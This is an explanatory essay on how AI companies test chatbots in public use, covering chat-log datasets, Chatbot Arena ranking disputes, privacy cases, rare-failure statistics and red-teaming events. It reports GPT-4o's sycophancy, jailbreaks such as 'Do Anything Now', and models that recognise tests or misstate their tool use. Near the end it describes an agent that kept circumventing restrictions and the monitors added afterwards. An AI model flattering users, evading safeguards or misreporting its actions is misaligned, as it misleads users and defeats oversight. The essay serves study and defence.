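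This evidence suggests that the label "research preview" was honest in November 2022, though OpenAI was researching a possible product as much as safety. The label was out of date from February 2023, when customers could pay $20 a month for dependable access, because those customers were not volunteers in a study. ChatGPT still made errors, so a warning about them still made sense. By December 2024, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and brought in $4 billion, and OpenAI's employees had turned "low-key research preview" into a running joke and a laptop sticker.

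Companies have a stronger reason to run a preview when a system can act as well as talk. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, might send the wrong email or order the wrong goods before anyone notices. Turley told The Verge in 2024 that OpenAI would release agents as gradually as possible, and that the last thing he wanted was a "big bang release" of software that could work for hours "with all your stuff".

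OpenAI's 2026 release of its Astra model came closer to that than ChatGPT's launch had. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organizations and added monitoring that can pause a conversation when an agent has possibly misread its instructions, so that the user can decide whether to continue. But under OpenAI's terms, any organizations using business accounts would supply no training data, and the company planned to widen access within days. A few days may be enough to catch a fault that affects many users or to adjust the monitoring, but they leave little time to collect rarer mistakes, retrain the model and test it again.

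## Who keeps the conversations, and did the users agree?

Meta published BlenderBot 3's conversations, so any researcher could use them to check Meta's conclusions. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's conversations private, and other companies did the same as their demos became products. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition and to the data being proprietary. Privacy is a better reason, since users who let a company read their chats haven't agreed to make them public.

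Outside researchers can no longer check a company's figures. Anyone could compare complaints with offensive replies in BlenderBot 3's data, but only OpenAI can make that comparison for ChatGPT. OpenAI also replays old conversations to new models before release, a test that outsiders can't repeat. Even researchers who get access may be unable to share their evidence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be published, so it repeated the analysis on a public collection.

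Outsiders can still question the chatbots themselves, but the companies don't always make clear whether they allow it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five developers in November 2025 and found that the terms left people who study security, psychology and society unsure what they may do.

### Free access in return for the logs

Some academics responded by running their own chatbot sites. They paid for the computing, let anyone chat for free, and published the conversations. The two best-known collections date from 2023 and 2024.

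| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Collection period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to the end of April 2024 |
| Models | 25 open and proprietary models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Internet addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Average length of a user's message | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| How users agreed | By accepting the site's terms of use | By accepting an agreement, then confirming publication in a second window |
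| Users' messages flagged by OpenAI's filter | 3.08%, in a small sample | 6.05% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site run by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley. About half of its conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the team's own chatbot, because it was the site's default. Zheng and colleagues removed conversations containing personal details but deliberately kept the unsafe ones. OpenAI's filter flagged messages in 54,427 conversations, or 5%. Zheng and colleagues expected the true share to be higher because they had found many harmful messages that the filter missed.

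Because the site hosted so many models, the team could compare rival companies' safeguards. They picked 50 conversations in which users had tried to jailbreak a model and gave the same prompts to several other models. The filter flagged 16% of the replies from Llama 2, a Meta model trained for safety, 34% from GPT-4 and 74% from a version of Alpaca. These figures are uncertain because the filter misses some harmful replies, but they are better evidence of how the models rank, since the same filter was used for all of them.

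*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. The researchers ran two toxicity detectors on the conversations. At least one detector flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers checked messages that only one detector had caught, most were toxic, so a laboratory that relies on a single filter will miss many toxic messages.

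Zhao and colleagues found that users copied many jailbreaks from the internet. One well-known prompt, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times and worked 16% of the time, while a more obscure one worked 71% of the time. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an update OpenAI made on 27 June. Outsiders can seldom see how a company's update affects real conversations.

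Neither collection represents ordinary users. Visitors to the Berkeley site were mostly hobbyists and researchers, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their chats as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, and others came through links on Reddit. WildChat's figure of 10.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT users in general send toxic messages.

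The public data are also getting old. WildChat-4.8M, a larger successor to WildChat, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge, irregular spikes in its later traffic and used only the conversations from before September 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew its 100,000 conversations from the original WildChat, so its findings concern models that were two or three years old. Free access is expensive to provide, and Zhao and colleagues had to suspend their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

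### Two answers and one vote

To keep people coming back, the Berkeley team had turned its site into a game called Chatbot Arena. (The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.) A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names.

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face weaker opponents than others. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a strength π, such that

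P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of their contests. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. On that scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the time.

Laboratories soon wanted scores for models they had not yet released. In March 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, published a policy that allowed "preview testing". Under the current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the laboratory supplies a model and the site enters it in contests under a code name. After at least 1,000 votes, the site sends the laboratory the result privately and removes the model. The site also shares conversations with the laboratory to help improve the model.

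A laboratory that tests an unreleased model under a code name gets much of what a public research demo offers, with less risk to its reputation. If the model insults a visitor, the visitor sees only the code name. Visitors can learn from the site that some models are unreleased, but they can't tell which company they are helping.

### The best of 27 tries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that private testing had distorted the ranking. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had models in the ranking, and they disclosed this. They combined records of about two million contests with a sample of 5,800 they collected from the site between January and March 2025. In that sample they identified 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4.

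A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the best of many scores will usually be too high, even if the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism that a company can benefit from noise by choosing its highest score. If a laboratory entered 27 identical copies of a model, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. That would raise the model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to only 53%, but where scores are this close, it could move the model up several places.

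The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated models varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Arena's argument is convincing as long as the company releases the model it tested and the site keeps collecting votes on it.

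Testing variants that really differ has a larger and more lasting effect. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena thinks it's good if its tests help companies find their best model. But the model that wins the most votes isn't necessarily the most useful, as Meta showed in April 2025.

### Llama 4's other version

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", according to an announcement quoted by Willison. That version ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, but it was not the one people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the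 downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". As he left Meta, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

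People vote for a friendly manner as well as a good answer, as they did with the hearts that Han and colleagues studied, so a developer who trains a chatbot to win votes will get more friendliness and more good answers.

### Who gets the visitors' questions?

Each contest also sends the visitor's question to the companies whose models answer it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% by its own count and accused the paper of leaving many of them out. The paper's two open categories total 38.6%, so the two sides' figures are close once they count the same models.

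The questions are valuable because they recur. About 7% of the December 2024 questions reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with none, 30% or 70% of it from the Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Meta model, respectively, on a test made from Arena visitors' questions. The copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy with none on a general knowledge exam.

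Arena objected that the test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly measure votes on the site. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but a company that trains on the site's questions probably still gets some advantage there. The exam scores suggest that little of this advantage carries over to other work.

Arena also denied that it had favoured large companies under an unstated policy. It said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the old one had not made this clear. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the companies' freedom to choose their best private score.

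The 2026 policy states the rule and labels a privately tested model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena still lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model partway through a test. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposed releasing all the data so that every developer could learn from it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site releases questions, votes and model pairings for some contests but withholds full conversation logs, partly for privacy.

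Academics built Arena to make up for the companies' secrecy, but it has since become a company with its own records. It sells evaluations to AI developers, and its chief executive announced in 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). The site has hosted more than 700 million conversations, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids visitors to extract data from the site automatically, including model names, so an outsider would probably now need the company's permission to repeat the sampling behind *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

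### Lee Luda and the private messages

Visitors to these sites knew they were talking to a chatbot, but Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built one from messages that people had sent to each other. It released the chatbot, Lee Luda, in December 2020 with the character of a 20-year-old student. Lee Luda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 after users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

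The complaints led South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to investigate where the replies had come from. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on 9.4 billion messages from the messaging service KakaoTalk, obtained from 600,000 users of its apps Text At and Science of Love, or nearly 16,000 messages per user. The company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses.

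Luda's developer had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Luda picked its replies. Cleverbot had also reused its visitors' sentences, but those visitors had typed them to a machine, while the women whose messages Luda repeated had probably written them to a partner or a friend.

Scatter Lab argued that its users had agreed, because the apps' login terms mentioned "New Service Development". The commission ruled that this was not explicit consent, because nobody could have foreseen from the phrase that their private messages would train a chatbot. In April 2021 it found eight violations of the law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks the total down into a surcharge of 55.5 million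 won and a fine of 47.8 million won.

The ruling was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for this kind of misuse, and its chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case. It still offers a useful test of consent, which is whether users could tell from the notice what the company would do with their words. WildChat's second window, which asked only about publication, easily passes that test, but a line in a long set of terms may not.

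### What do users agree to now?

Under Arena's 2026 terms, visitors own what they write but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it. AI developers who receive it may have no duty to keep it confidential. The terms also forbid visitors to enter sensitive personal information, such as medical details. If a visitor breaks this rule, for example by asking about a rash, the company may still keep the question.

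The companies behind the main commercial assistants mostly train on personal chats unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King at Stanford University, found that six leading American companies trained their models on users' messages. Only some let users opt out, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that Anthropic had been an exception until September 2025, when it began training on consumers' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, unless they opted out.

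Claude and ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training in the settings, and ChatGPT users no longer have to turn off their history to do so. Opting out prevents future training but can't remove what a model has already learned. The default matters because many people never open the settings. BlenderBot 3's pre-ticked box also relied on people leaving the default unchanged.

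Storage periods differ widely. In 2025, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. That year, Google kept conversations with its Gemini assistant for 18 months by default, and could keep those that human reviewers had read for up to three years. WildChat's agreement allowed its researchers to keep data for as long as necessary.

### What removing names protects

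Software can find and delete most names, phone numbers and email addresses in a conversation, which protects users from anyone who searches the data for a particular name. The deletion has to happen before training, because a language model can memorize its training text and repeat it to strangers. The chatbot Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The same paper cites an estimate that at least 0.1% of samples from GPT-2 contained verbatim text from its training data, some of it personal.

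Removal also misses some personal details. Scatter Lab posted 1,431 messages alongside its models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the commission found 22 first names and 34 places in them. Even software that caught every name and place would leave in the circumstances of a person's life, which are often what the conversation is about.

In WildChat, such details can be combined across conversations. Zhao and colleagues replaced each internet address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, so a researcher can collect all the chats from one address. Suppose the woman with the allergic sister also asks about bus times from her village and, a week later, pastes in a job advert from her school. A neighbour who read all of these chats might recognise her, even though no single chat identifies her.

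Zhao and colleagues wrote that tracing a conversation back to an individual was not feasible, but acknowledged that others could link one user's chats. The claim about tracing is reasonable for the hashed address but harder to defend for the text of the chats. Linking chats by address is unreliable because people share and change addresses, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution.

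An earlier version of LMArena's *FAQ* promised that shared data were "always anonymous and never linked to you". The current version calls them "de-identified", a more modest and accurate claim because it describes what the company does to the data, not whether a determined reader could work out who the users are. Researchers have already downloaded copies of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and nobody can recall those copies, even if a company deletes a user's chats on request.

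## What does public use reveal that tests before release miss?

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all tested their chatbots before release, and the public still found faults in Tay, BlenderBot 3, Galactica and ChatGPT within hours or days. This is partly because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while language models in public use answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). But running more tests would not have revealed some faults, because the laboratories were asking the wrong questions or measuring the wrong thing.

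### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 100,000. If every conversation has the same small chance p of going wrong, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears in any given conversation with probability p, the chance that it appears in none of n conversations is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.00001 and n = 2,000, that chance is about 98%, so the laboratory has about a 2% chance of finding the fault before release. A million public conversations should contain about ten failures, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000.

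| Conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million fault | Highest plausible rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | 2% | 0.02% | 1 in 667 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% | 1 in 33,333 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% | 1 in 333,333 |

The last column comes from the "rule of three", which statisticians use when a test finds no failures. If n conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the formula above, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations would be about 5%. A laboratory with 2,000 clean tests can therefore rule out rates above 0.15% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.15% would still produce about 1,500 failures in a million conversations.

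Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since 3/n is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. A laboratory would need 300,000 conversations without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000.

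Someone also has to notice the failure. BlenderBot 3's visitors correctly reported only about one in 25 inappropriate replies. If another chatbot's users reported failures at the same rate, the ten failures in a million conversations would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one complaint.

The simple formula treats all conversations as equally risky, which they aren't. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, give each question its own probability of a bad answer, so that the chance of at least one failure becomes

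1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A chatbot can answer a question well once and badly the next time, so a tester who asks once and gets a safe reply learns little about a fault that shows up in one reply out of 200. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how often each question would produce a bad answer if people asked it repeatedly. They used the pattern among the ten riskiest questions in the test set to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

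In this method, the logarithm of the worst question's probability of getting a bad answer shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a bad answer one time in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the worst of 1,000 questions gets a bad answer one time in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent has gone from −3 to −2, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives an exponent of −1.33 for the worst of 10,000 questions, or a bad answer about 5% of the time. For the worst of 100,000 questions, the rate is about 13%.

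When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but a developer who has seen no failures could otherwise rely only on the rule of three. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten questions happen to be the riskiest in the test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions resemble the ones the public will ask.

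### Questions that testers don't ask

A test set with no questions about allergies, however large, won't reveal that a chatbot recommends almond cake to people with nut allergies. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that this problem is built into large language models. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average performance will improve, but not which abilities it will gain. Because people can type anything, some of those abilities may stay unknown until somebody asks for them.

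Researchers at Anthropic gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. With the right messages, players could get the game to discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through what looked like a single-purpose product. A tester who checked only the game's fantasy storytelling would have missed this.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether models of various sizes could predict which criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task the researchers believed nobody should give to a language model. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose. When the question mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

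Nobody had set out to build this ability, so a list of the model's intended uses would not have led a tester to look for it. Researchers still found it without the public's help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models have abilities their developers didn't plan, but weaker evidence that only public release can reveal them.

Testing a smaller version of a model first could also miss a harmful ability, because abilities can appear suddenly as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time.

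Experts and ordinary users also find different faults. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, for example, got worse at catching crowdworkers' attacks after Meta retrained it on the public's messages. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends inviting the public to join red teaming because people without special training may try "off-label" uses that experts overlook, or expose failures in other languages and cultures. A small trial with ordinary users can bring the test questions closer to real ones, but as Jones and colleagues point out, it can't account for later changes in what people ask.

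### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy. The fault was neither rare nor hard to provoke, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained the tests and the decision to launch. Willison (2025) found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

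The update made several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI adds up several reward signals, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

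Before the launch, the new version generally scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

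OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model in what it called "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable figures from its users than to the vague unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives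 with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The public's feedback therefore helped to cause the fault and later helped to reveal it, probably because ratings and complaints measured different things. A thumbs-up rates only one reply, and people enjoy compliments. They become suspicious when the chatbot admires everything they write, or when a stranger posts a screenshot of the same praise for a terrible idea. They can describe that pattern in a complaint, but not by rating a single reply.

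A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the users presumably saw plenty of flattery and liked it. Testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident. Meta had the same problem when it trained its assistant to earn hearts, and the assistant received more of them as its replies got worse.

It is less certain how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the ratings, and neither account includes such a comparison.

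OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early. This should help if OpenAI reads the volunteers' written comments, but if it only counts their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it will repeat its mistake with a smaller and more enthusiastic group.

### Demos built to be attacked

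Some public demos exist only to find faults. For two and a half days in August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could try to make chatbots misbehave. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Three outside organizations, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence, ran the event, and the White House helped design it. According to the White House's account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), the companies would get the data to improve their models.

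The challenges covered 21 topics, from cybersecurity to misinformation, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports totals of 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. Participants submitted a conversation for judging when they thought they had succeeded. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for false claims about geography and 45% for false claims about law. The chatbots were harder to trick into breaking their rules.

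These percentages are based only on the 2,702 attempts that participants submitted, which presumably left out most of the conversations in which the chatbot had behaved well, so they don't show that the chatbots got 76% of sums wrong. The event was also smaller than it sounds for measuring rare faults. Divided among eight models, the conversations come to about 2,200 each, little more than the 2,000 tests in the earlier calculation. Red teamers can find more faults than that calculation suggests because they deliberately look for them, but for the same reason their results can't show how often ordinary users will encounter those faults.

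Later events were more systematic. At DEF CON in 2024, participants practised reporting flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off tricks that worked on several, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024). That autumn, a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and tested three models. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models, and NIST reported that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

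Anthropic ran a narrower test from 3 to 10 February 2025 to see whether new safety classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks, in which a single approach gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had its chatbot Claude generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

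Anthropic had already tested a prototype privately. For two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a prize of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. Anthropic built a cheaper version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by software. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

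Anthropic then put the improved version on a public page and challenged anyone to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it and spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

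The public challenge proved that a universal jailbreak existed, which the 4.4% figure could not have established. The public's success within a week is hard to compare with the invited testers' failure over two months, because the two groups spent similar amounts of time in total and attacked different versions of the system with different questions. The public demo was also easier to beat in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

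### Replaying old conversations to a new model

A developer with a chatbot already in service has millions of real questions from users, and it can put them to its next model before release. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation and introduced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI first removed names and other identifying information, and used only conversations from people who let it train on their chats.

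The software picks a user's message at random, deletes the old model's reply and everything after it, and has the new model reply instead. In the birthday cake example, the new model would see the question about the sister with the nut allergy but not the almond recipe. Another model then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model checks each reply for known faults, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

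Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of fault. Their forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. They also compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. Those tests had produced no extremist replies from any version, so they predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the older tests in 16.

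Replay forecast some faults much more accurately than others. False statements by the model about its use of tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, close to the 198 that replay had predicted. Replies classed as emotional reliance, one of the worries raised by the flattering GPT-4o, rose from about 13 to 32 per 100,000, but replay had predicted a slight fall to 11. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The true rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

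Simply assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as replay. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would do better, and their results did not support it. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score they had chosen. Among the 11 faults whose rate changed by at least half, replay was closer for eight. These are the changes a laboratory most wants to know about, but nobody can tell before release which faults will be in that group, and a forecast of no change is bound to do poorly there.

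The researchers also improved their software and filed new forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, though before looking at the results. They blame most of the largest errors on differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can reduce. Much of the error remained when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to it, which supports this explanation.

Replay is also harder for models to recognize as a test than written tests are, which matters because newer models can often recognize a test and may behave better during one. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

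The method can't show what happens after the first new reply. A person who gets a flattering answer, for example, may come back with a more personal question. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns. The old conversations also come from people who knew what the old model could do, so if a new version can book travel or edit videos, nobody will have asked the old one for that. The data leave out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

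Replaying conversations is also unlikely to reveal very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting the totals. For example, if the software picked risky conversations 100 times as often as others, each failure among them would count as a hundredth of a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists other recent methods for estimating rare failures, including some that use measurements from inside the model. All of these methods still need questions that can trigger the fault.

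Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run a rougher version of the test on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of its conversations, Williams and colleagues got an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related faults than for others. This is unsurprising, since 3% of the WildChat sample consisted of a single message saying hello, and people in 2023 mostly used chatbots to chat.

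Agent sessions are difficult to replay even with recent data. An agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Once the imitating model had access to copies of the original files and records of earlier responses, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

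### Faults that appeared in internal use

During limited internal use, OpenAI found faults in an agent that its existing tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the agent, a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

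This kind of persistence is hard to find with short tests. A model that needs an hour to get past a barrier will pass any test that ends after ten minutes. Checking its actions one at a time doesn't help much either, because each can look acceptable even when together they lead to something the user would have forbidden.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. It then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI restored limited internal access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several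 weeks.

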